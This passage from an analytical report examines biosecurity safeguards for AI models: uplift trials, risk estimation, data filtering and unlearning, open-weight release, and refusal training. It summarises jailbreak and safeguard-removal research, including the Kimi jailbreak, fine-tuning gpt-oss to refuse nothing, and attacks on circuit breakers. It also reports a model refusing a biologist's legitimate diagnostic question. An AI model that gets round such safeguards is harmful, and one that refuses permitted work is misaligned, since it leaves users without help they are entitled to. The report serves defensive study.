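Trials with people take months and cost a lot, so direct evidence is often scarcest for the newest models. By February 2026, Anthropic had not repeated its planning trial for Opus 4.6 and reported the results for Opus 4 instead. It reserves such trials for models less capable than its frontier ones, where the result could decide whether a model needs the stronger protections, because its most capable models get those protections automatically.

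This policy makes sense for known weapons, because a trial would not change what Anthropic does, but it leaves outsiders with little information about how much the strongest models would help a novice. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessments, the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview, which followed Opus 4.6, had probably crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons. It also judged that the model could provide specific information that saved even experts substantial time.

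For novel weapons, however, Anthropic still argues that its models are below the threshold. In one trial, it gave PhD-level experts access to a model and asked them to write a step-by-step protocol for a challenging virology task. Anthropic would consider the danger ruled out if the protocols averaged at least 1.8 critical failures. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 5.6.

Anthropic also had specialists question Opus 4.6 for two days about designing new threats. They found it useful for summarising literature and producing many ideas quickly. They also found that it invented citations, agreed too readily with the user and could not reliably tell promising ideas from implausible ones. Similar weaknesses in strategic judgment were central to Anthropic's case for Mythos 5.1.

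*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an independent assessment of the public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below the threshold for novel weapons, but argues that the conclusion depends too much on the opinions of a few people. Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens. The reviewers estimate that, at Anthropic's prices and salaries, the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can use more computation, so a tight limit can make a model look less capable than it is. The reviewers' greatest concern was that Anthropic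 had not disclosed any outside assessment of the model's biological and chemical abilities, although it had arranged outside reviews of other risks.

Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Mythos 5. He thinks the evidence pointed to considerable uplift, and that Anthropic partly explained it away by stressing the model's poor strategic judgment. He also notes that Anthropic took the danger very seriously in practice, severely restricting biology questions.

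### Whether laboratory skill is still the main obstacle

Sceptics base their case on tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that scientists acquire much of the necessary skill by working together for years, and that written instructions convey little of it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths.

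An attacker also needs materials, equipment and a place to work unnoticed, which a chatbot cannot provide. The Active Site trial supports the sceptics too. About 95% of the participants with AI models did not finish, even though they had a proper laboratory, supplied materials and no need for secrecy.

The main reply is that the participants used models from mid-2025. Opus 4.6 came out half a year after the trial ended, and Mowshowitz describes the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equivalent to several release cycles. People may also have become better at using the models. Models may also be able to supply some tacit knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test covers the practical problems that instructions leave out, and a model that can analyze a photograph of a failed experiment might replace some of the advice an experienced colleague would give.

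This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because it shows that the trial is out of date but not that newer models would produce a different result. Better models should help if beginners failed because they lacked information, but would help much less if they failed because their hands were unsteady or they ran out of time. Only another laboratory trial could settle this, and newer models would probably be available again by the time researchers published it.

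Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that it is difficult to measure how much a model helps with biology, because the data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and tacit knowledge is hard to quantify. These problems make it hard even to establish how well people do without AI.

Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report on an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. In the survey, 70% said that AI already makes it meaningfully more likely that someone will develop a biological weapon, or that it will make this more likely within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled actors and states. However, the survey measures opinion, and most respondents had presumably seen the same few studies as everyone else.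 The known misuse cases do not settle the question either, since Anthropic does not regard those it has found as evidence of an imminent threat.

### Turning a test result into an estimate of risk

If a trial found that a model enabled many more beginners to make a virus, a developer or government would still need to know how much more likely an epidemic had become. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI policy nonprofit GovAI, proposes a method for working this out. The report covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic.

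His model has six inputs:

- A: the number of people in a group, such as science graduates
- L: the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
- O: the share whom the authorities or other defences would still stop
- R: the chance that one of them tries in a given year
- E: the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- D: the number of deaths if it does

In simplified form, the calculation is

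expected deaths per year = Σ [A × L × (1 − O) × R] × E × D,

where Σ means adding up the results for three groups: laboratory biologists with PhDs, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else he counts as relevant. Righetti gives each uncertain input a range and runs the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges.

A trial result enters the model through L. Righetti considers a future AI that enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers produce satisfactory plans. He estimates that there are about 20 million such graduates and assumes that 1% of them could already make such a virus. The AI would raise this share to 11%, increasing the number of capable graduates from 200,000 to 2.2 million.

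Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody took further precautions. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the increase at about $100 billion, the level OpenAI's framework defines as severe harm. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, he thinks expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year.

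The ranges around these estimates are very wide. The 1.0% could be as low as 0.15%, which is Righetti's central estimate without the AI, or as high as 13%. Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, typically a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were reviewing his work and his numbers could have influenced theirs.

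Some of the inputs have much better support than others. Education statistics give a fair idea of how many people have science degrees, and laboratory trials can roughly measure L. The Active Site results suggest that models from mid-2025 did not produce the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario, although the trial's participants and tasks did not exactly match those in the scenario. No trial can measure how many people would try to start an epidemic. Righetti puts this at about 0.03 per million capable science graduates each year and assumes that the AI would double it. No test result supports this assumption, which doubles the group's contribution to the risk.

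E and D are also guesses, because no lone attacker has ever started an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti estimates them from comparisons with other kinds of events, case studies of past attacks and experts' judgment. Since the model multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in any one of the last three inputs changes the answer tenfold. The model is mainly useful for finding where people disagree. For example, two experts who accept the same trial result can reach very different conclusions about the danger because they disagree about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

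Anthropic applies similar reasoning to novel weapons in its August 2026 report. According to Mowshowitz, it puts the chance that a given threat actor tries to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors.

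Mowshowitz considers several of these figures too low. He points out that Anthropic believes secret weapons programmes are probably operating, and he thinks the history of such programmes makes accidental release more likely than the company assumes. He also objects to treating 1 in 50 as the high end, because the threat model is very uncertain and may be wrong. He argues that even a risk of 1 in 50 per decade would make prevention extremely important.

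## Removing dangerous knowledge, and the problem of open-weight models

Refusals and classifiers are meant to stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge. A developer can also try to remove that knowledge from the model, so that even a successful jailbreak would produce nothing useful.

There are two ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Data filtering keeps hazardous documents out of the training text, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning changes a finished model's parameters to make it lose hazardous knowledge it has already learned. If a developer later finds that a filter missed something, they may have to repeat weeks or months of pre-training. Unlearning takes far less computation and can begin after a test has revealed a problem, but experiments so far suggest that its effects are easy to reverse.

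### How a filter chooses documents

Pre-training text can run to hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, designed a filter that sorts them in two stages:

1. A language model made a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. Software then searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two of them. About 92% passed at this point.
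2. A small classifier read the rest and estimated the probability that each document was about hazardous biology. The software dropped any document that scored above a set limit.

The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents, such as an ordinary biology text that mentions pathogens, from being removed. Because it processed only a small share of the documents, the filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

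The researchers' strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in main pre-training and 9.36% in a final stage that focuses on specialised, high-quality text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and misses short hazardous passages in documents that look innocent. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from snippets in a few of its English training documents.

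Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. The model either saw a flagged token without learning to predict it, or saw a placeholder instead. They tested this on medicine, because their models were too small to show any really dangerous ability, and tried to keep the models' knowledge of biology intact. For each filtered model they calculated

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

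For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold when documents were removed and more than 7,000-fold when tokens were removed. Both figures rose with model size. This is encouraging for developers of large models, although the largest model tested is tiny by current standards.

### What "Deep Ignorance" measured

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test that Li, Pan and colleagues created in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). WMDP has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The biology questions cover harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones, so researchers can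 publish the questions.

Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them.

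The filtered models scored above chance on the first version, though clearly below the unfiltered model, and no better than chance on the second. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of text. A safeguard's ability to survive such changes is called tamper resistance. Safeguards added after pre-training had typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is a small update to the parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of text on the subjects the filter had removed. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

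O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think suitable text would be harder to get than computation. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly hazardous material would probably require more expertise to assemble. It is unknown how much of this material an attacker would need.

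The study is also limited because it used only multiple-choice questions, its models were weaker than other open models of their size, and a better attack might have recovered more knowledge. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Earlier studies that filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for knowledge because detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude without knowing any particular fact.

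They also tried adding false information about hazardous biology to the training text. This did not help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned to guess better from text that merely sounded like biology.

### What filtering costs, and why developers' results differ

Filtering takes little computation, and neither study found much damage to unrelated abilities. Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered medical questions correctly about a tenth as often as unfiltered ones, but were hardly worse at following ordinary instructions. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably, which is some evidence that a model need not understand a danger to refuse it.

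The harm to legitimate users is harder to see, because a standard exam may not include the specialised questions a virologist would ask. A filter that removes 8% of all documents to catch a much smaller number of hazardous ones must also remove a lot of useful biology.

Developers' own results have been less impressive. Anthropic scored the documents in a model's training text for harmfulness and removed those above a limit. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it subtracts the 25% that guessing would achieve:

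(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%.

The model knew little to begin with, so the experiment could not show what filtering would do to a strong one.

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of their training data and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the biology data. gpt-oss and o4-mini did about equally well on biology.

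This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed every document the search flagged. Large models can learn a fact from a few examples, so they may still learn it from the half of a dataset that remains. A partial cut therefore seems to achieve little, and a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data means very little without details. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

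Some developers also filter the training data of biology models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open's leaves out many viral proteins. The paper treats it as an open question whether the filtering results from language models also apply to biology models.

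### Why unlearned knowledge often returns

Researchers who work on unlearning divide the training text into a forget set, which contains the hazardous material, and a retain set, which contains what the model should still know. An unlearning method U then produces

new model = U(original model, forget set, retain set).

Ideally, the new model would behave as if its developer had trained it from scratch without the forget set. It would score near 25% on WMDP and no lower than before on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

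Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method called RMU together with the benchmark. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations, that later parts of the model use. RMU changes the model's parameters so that the representations of hazardous text point in a random direction and contain little useful information for those later parts. It is also designed to leave the representations of harmless text unchanged.

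Methods like this can produce good unlearning scores, but they sometimes remove a lot of harmless knowledge as well. In *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025), three versions of another method cut a small model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 65% to about 27%, but they also cut its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58% to about 41%.

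Unlearning can damage a model in ways that MMLU does not measure, even when the MMLU score hardly changes. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes a search for harmless questions that the original model could answer and the unlearned model could not. The unlearned model gave extremely poor answers to 75.2% of the test questions closely related to the removed material and to 98.7% of those on unrelated subjects. The researchers generated these questions to expose gaps, so the percentages do not measure how much of its total knowledge a model loses. Still, the results show that a good MMLU score is weak evidence that unlearning has left a model's other knowledge intact.

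Unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it, which is a more serious problem for defenders. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes this to neurons that learn to suppress the unwanted knowledge. Further training can weaken that suppression, even if it doesn't involve biology. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Stickland (2024) in which fine-tuning on unrelated data restored what the model had supposedly lost. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports the same kind of recovery from harmless text. A company could therefore undo the safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

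Some studies make unlearning look easier than it is. To get a clean test, researchers often teach a model a few invented facts and then try to remove them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that, in models that handle images as well as text, such facts disappeared much faster than knowledge from pre-training. An invented fact has few connections to the model's other knowledge, whereas virology overlaps with much of biology and medicine.

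Researchers have tried to make unlearning harder to reverse by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning and training the model to withstand it. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, the best-known method of this kind, because earlier work had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* points out that the knowledge remains in the model's parameters after such training.

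As a compromise, that paper explores gathering the hazardous knowledge in designated parts of the model that the developer can delete before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that a related technique has an advantage over filtering because it can produce two models, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without. The protection would depend on how much of the knowledge had leaked into the remaining parts.

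### What a model can do without having learned the material

A filtered model can still use information that is given to it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and found that their filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. A model with a search tool could find such documents itself.

They added circuit breaking, a kind of further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The models then resisted answering even with the summary available. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the documents.

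O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can find a document through a model's search tool could also find it without the model, so the extra help is probably small. This is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a beginner who has the right papers and cannot understand them, since strong models are good at explaining and combining documents. With a closed model, a developer could make use of this ability by filtering the model's training text and then letting only trusted users connect it to a library of dual-use research.

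A model that can solve research problems might also infer some of the facts its developer filtered out, because hazardous biology rests on ordinary genetics, biochemistry and laboratory practice, which a filter has to leave in for the model to be useful to scientists. Details that people know only from experiments would be harder to infer. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too small to test this, so the results are good evidence that filtering limits what a weak model knows, but much poorer evidence that it would limit what a frontier model could work out.

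### What remains after a download

A developer that keeps its model's parameters private can run classifiers alongside the model, watch for misuse and close accounts. These measures don't reach someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. That person can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model until it stops refusing. Only safeguards inside the parameters come with the download, and most of those are fairly easy to remove.

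SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of OpenAI's closed model relied heavily on its outer safeguards. With the biology classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. With its full safeguards on, it refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. SecureBio's test exposed the weakness before release and OpenAI could repair it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

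This also makes test results for open-weight models hard to interpret. Agarwal (2026), an independent auditor, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the company's own service, with its filter active, and as a copy hosted elsewhere without a filter. The results differed considerably, but he had also switched off the copy's reasoning, so the missing filter may explain only part of the difference. Even so, refusal rates measured on a company's own chat service are weak evidence about the version an attacker would use.

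### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, biological data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the resources to build such a model from scratch. They trained private copies of gpt-oss to comply with every request and to be as capable as possible in biology.

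The copies refused almost nothing. On OpenAI's biology tests, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on everything else. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold for biology. The modified model was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing.

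OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded the model had not reached High even after this training. OpenAI also found that on most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. It had not given the other models the same extra training, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

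This is a much better test than counting how often the released version refuses, because it measures what the model can do after an attacker changes it. Its conclusion may not last, though, because people can combine a downloaded model with better tools and training methods for years afterwards, and OpenAI cannot withdraw it. The comparison with existing open models also has a weakness as a basis for decisions. If every developer adds only a little to what is already available, each release looks acceptable while the total capability available to attackers rises.

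### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, and there is little public evidence about their biological risk. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing institutes, evaluates the model's hacking ability. The American institute also assessed the cyber capabilities of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. Neither assessment measures how much these models would help someone make a pathogen.

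The most widely reported biology finding comes from Mindgard. In a BBC story published in September 2026, the firm said it had discovered in July that it could jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, which then explained how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that after the jailbreak the model would discuss any topic and suggest other harmful ones. Moonshot began an internal review and said it was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

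Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits from publicity about insecure models. That is no reason to doubt the jailbreak worked, since many others have broken similar safeguards. But Mindgard did not show that Kimi's answers were correct or would have helped anyone succeed. The jailbreak also matters less than the headlines suggest because Kimi is an open-weight model. Moonshot can fix its own service, but an attacker could download the model and retrain it instead of jailbreaking it.

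*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks, rather than bioweapons, from the training of a frontier model before its open release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company told Reuters that it did not want to release open weights that would extend the limit of such models' cyber capabilities.

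Moonshot therefore only slightly reduced a large increase. One reason may be that it did not train a new model from scratch. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as built on the same base as K3 and different mainly in its later training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training. Another reason may be that exploiting a flaw takes general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Biology presents a similar difficulty, because useful and dangerous work require many of the same skills.

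Neither Constantin nor Maier describes a similar cut for biology, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also presents the change as a response to fears about hacking. Among these open releases, gpt-oss is the clearer example of a developer filtering biology data, and halving that data had little measurable effect.

### How much time the gap gives defenders

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. More recent examples suggest a shorter gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 had strong hacking abilities of the kind Claude Mythos Preview had introduced five months earlier. On one coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% by Moonshot's own figures, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

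Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and none of these figures measures ability in biology. Anthropic has applied its stronger protections since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If the older estimate, that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind, also holds for biology, then models of similar ability became available for download between late 2025 and mid-2026, and anyone who downloaded them could remove any protections they had.

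A delay helps only if defenders use it. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Software companies can often distribute a fix within days. Vaccines, stockpiles and better disease surveillance usually take longer than five months, so the same head start helps less in biology. Governments could still use the time to predict, from tests of closed models, what open models will soon be able to do, and to extend the screening of DNA orders, which is a backstop whichever model a buyer has used.

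### Whether developers should release the weights

Open release has benefits that a closed service cannot fully match. Researchers can study how a model works, hospitals and laboratories can run it without sending their data to another company, and control of the technology is less concentrated in a few firms. Much of the research on safeguards also depends on open models. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could investigate what filtering changes inside a model.

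Biologists have a more immediate reason to want open models, because closed ones refuse some of their ordinary questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test in which a molecular biologist asked several models to research a laboratory method used in clinical diagnosis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The biologist gave Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model, both open-weight, 85% each, and gave the older Claude Opus 5 75%. With one question and one judge, the test is weak evidence of which model is best at biology, but it shows how overcautious safeguards hinder a scientist and why some will prefer a model with no safeguards.

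Supporters also argue that openness helps defenders. Moonshot says that open weights let more organisations check their own software. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) argues that closed models are not inherently safer. Both arguments are about cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. They apply only partly to biology, because a model that helps a scientist understand a pathogen does not by itself protect anyone from it.

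The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that release is permanent. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict it the same day, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has it or see what they ask it. Some developers also make little effort with the safeguards they control. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

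One country cannot solve this problem by restricting only its own developers, because people can download open-weight models released in other countries. Analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) think China may soon change its rules as its models catch up, but it would have to weigh security against an open-weight strategy that has served its industry well.

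The strength of each case depends on what the model can do. If a model adds almost nothing to a beginner's chances of making a bioweapon, the benefits of openness are real and a ban would protect very little. But no known method of filtering or unlearning would reliably stop a determined person with the weights from getting help from a model that could substantially help a novice make a pandemic pathogen. A developer therefore needs to test a modified version of its model as severely as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, and to do so while it can still decide not to release the weights.

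## Training a model to refuse under attack

Filtering and unlearning still leave frontier models with a lot of biology knowledge, so developers also train them to refuse dangerous requests. Ordinary refusal training works well when a request is plainly harmful, but less well when someone hides the purpose. This is because it rewards the model for declining requests that resemble its training examples and does little to teach it what a dangerous answer would contain.

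*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 refused a question about fireworks when its wording hinted at a harmful purpose, but fully answered a neutrally worded request for the same information.

### Why refusals can be shallow

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. They took a set of harmful answers and compared a refusal-trained model with the original model it came from. At each position k in an answer, they measured how much the two models disagreed about the next token:

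Dₖ = Σ P_trained(v) × log [P_trained(v) ÷ P_original(v)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, and both probabilities take into account the request and the answer so far. Dₖ is zero when the models agree completely. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after them, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the original would have.

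Whether a model refused also depended mostly on the opening words of its reply. Llama 2's chat version began its replies to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The original Llama 2, which had no refusal training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers made it start with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to as little as 2.1%.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers never start to help and then refuse halfway through. Later training rewards the model for its own replies, which nearly always open with a refusal, so the model is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once a refusal has begun, the rest is easy to predict, so training on those later tokens teaches the model very little.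 The paper also argues that a reply can turn harmful partway through, so protecting only the opening would not be enough.

Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that start with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, which often made the models more robust against common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from training in stages. Its measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training.

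### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and rewarding it for resisting. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version for language models. It also introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, including a category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. No defence worked against every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

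R2D2 is a model trained to resist the adversarial suffixes of 2023. A later comparison found that suffixes succeeded against it 7.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for an ordinary Mistral chat model. But PAIR, an attack that writes readable jailbreaks, still succeeded 59.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with 69.5% against the ordinary model, so R2D2 had mostly learned to resist the attack it had seen. It also scored 6.00 out of 10 on a test of conversation, while the ordinary model scored 7.60.

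Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* also warns that a model trained on handmade attacks may fail against new ones, even in the same scenario, because people can write only a limited number of examples.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model alongside the models it attacks. The attacker earns a reward whenever it makes another model fail, and the defenders earn rewards for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. With a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers used many defenders. The training took about as much computation as the corresponding stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

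OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. When tested on the stronger half and on kinds of task left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and up to 89% in some tests. These results are for prompt injection. GPT-Red also practised getting models to break their refusals, including on biology, but these results do not show how much that practice helped. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

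Adversarial training can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests, but *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) suggests that this is avoidable, at least in a small model. Training an attacker and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender together sharply reduced the attack success rate, and the defender still answered harmless requests. A more capable attacker produced a more robust defender.

### Circuit breakers

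Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to defend models without having to anticipate attacks. Many different inputs can lead to the same harmful answer, so they aimed to disrupt the model's internal processing as it writes that answer.

Like the unlearning method RMU, circuit breaking changes a model's representations. Let r be the original model's representation of a piece of text and r′ the new model's. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

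a × max(0, cos(r, r′)) for harmful text + b × ‖r − r′‖ for harmless text.

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns harmful representations away from their original direction, which makes them useless for continuing the answer. The second term keeps harmless representations unchanged. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the first term and ends with the two terms weighted equally.

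The researchers ran ten tests, one with plain requests and nine with attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on a Llama 3 model, and neither lost much general ability. However, false positives rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. The training protected best against the kinds of harm its examples covered, so a developer worried about biology would need examples from biology.

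These were the most promising results of 2024, but a month later *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported an attack with a 100% success rate. The attack requires access to the model's internals, so it is mainly a problem for open-weight models.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to consider whether they should answer at all. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that earlier models failed partly because they had to respond instantly, and partly because they had to work out the rules from labelled examples without ever seeing the rules themselves. Its method has four steps:

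1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Show it the relevant part of the safety policy with each request, and record its reasoning and its answer.
3. Filter these examples, remove the policy text from the prompts and train the model on what is left, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can read the policy scores the answers.

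OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thought the method worked well for this purpose, but pointed out that the jailbreaks in the test predated models that reason about policies. He expected attackers to design new jailbreaks.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the training rewards. Yuan and colleagues call the new method safe-completion, because it judges the content of the answer instead of guessing the user's intent. For each answer,

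reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model learns to give the general explanation.

Safe-completion training suits biology, where Yuan and colleagues say that most high-risk questions are dual-use. They tested it on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. In a controlled comparison, where only the safety training differed, safe-completion was as safe as refusal training and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was also much safer than o3, and 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 differed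 from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence. It suggests that in biology the method mainly made safe answers more helpful.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) also has the model judge an answer. The model plans a short reply, then checks whether it is safe before giving a final one. The paper reports that the method resisted a range of jailbreaks well with few false positives, and that as few as 500 training examples could be effective.

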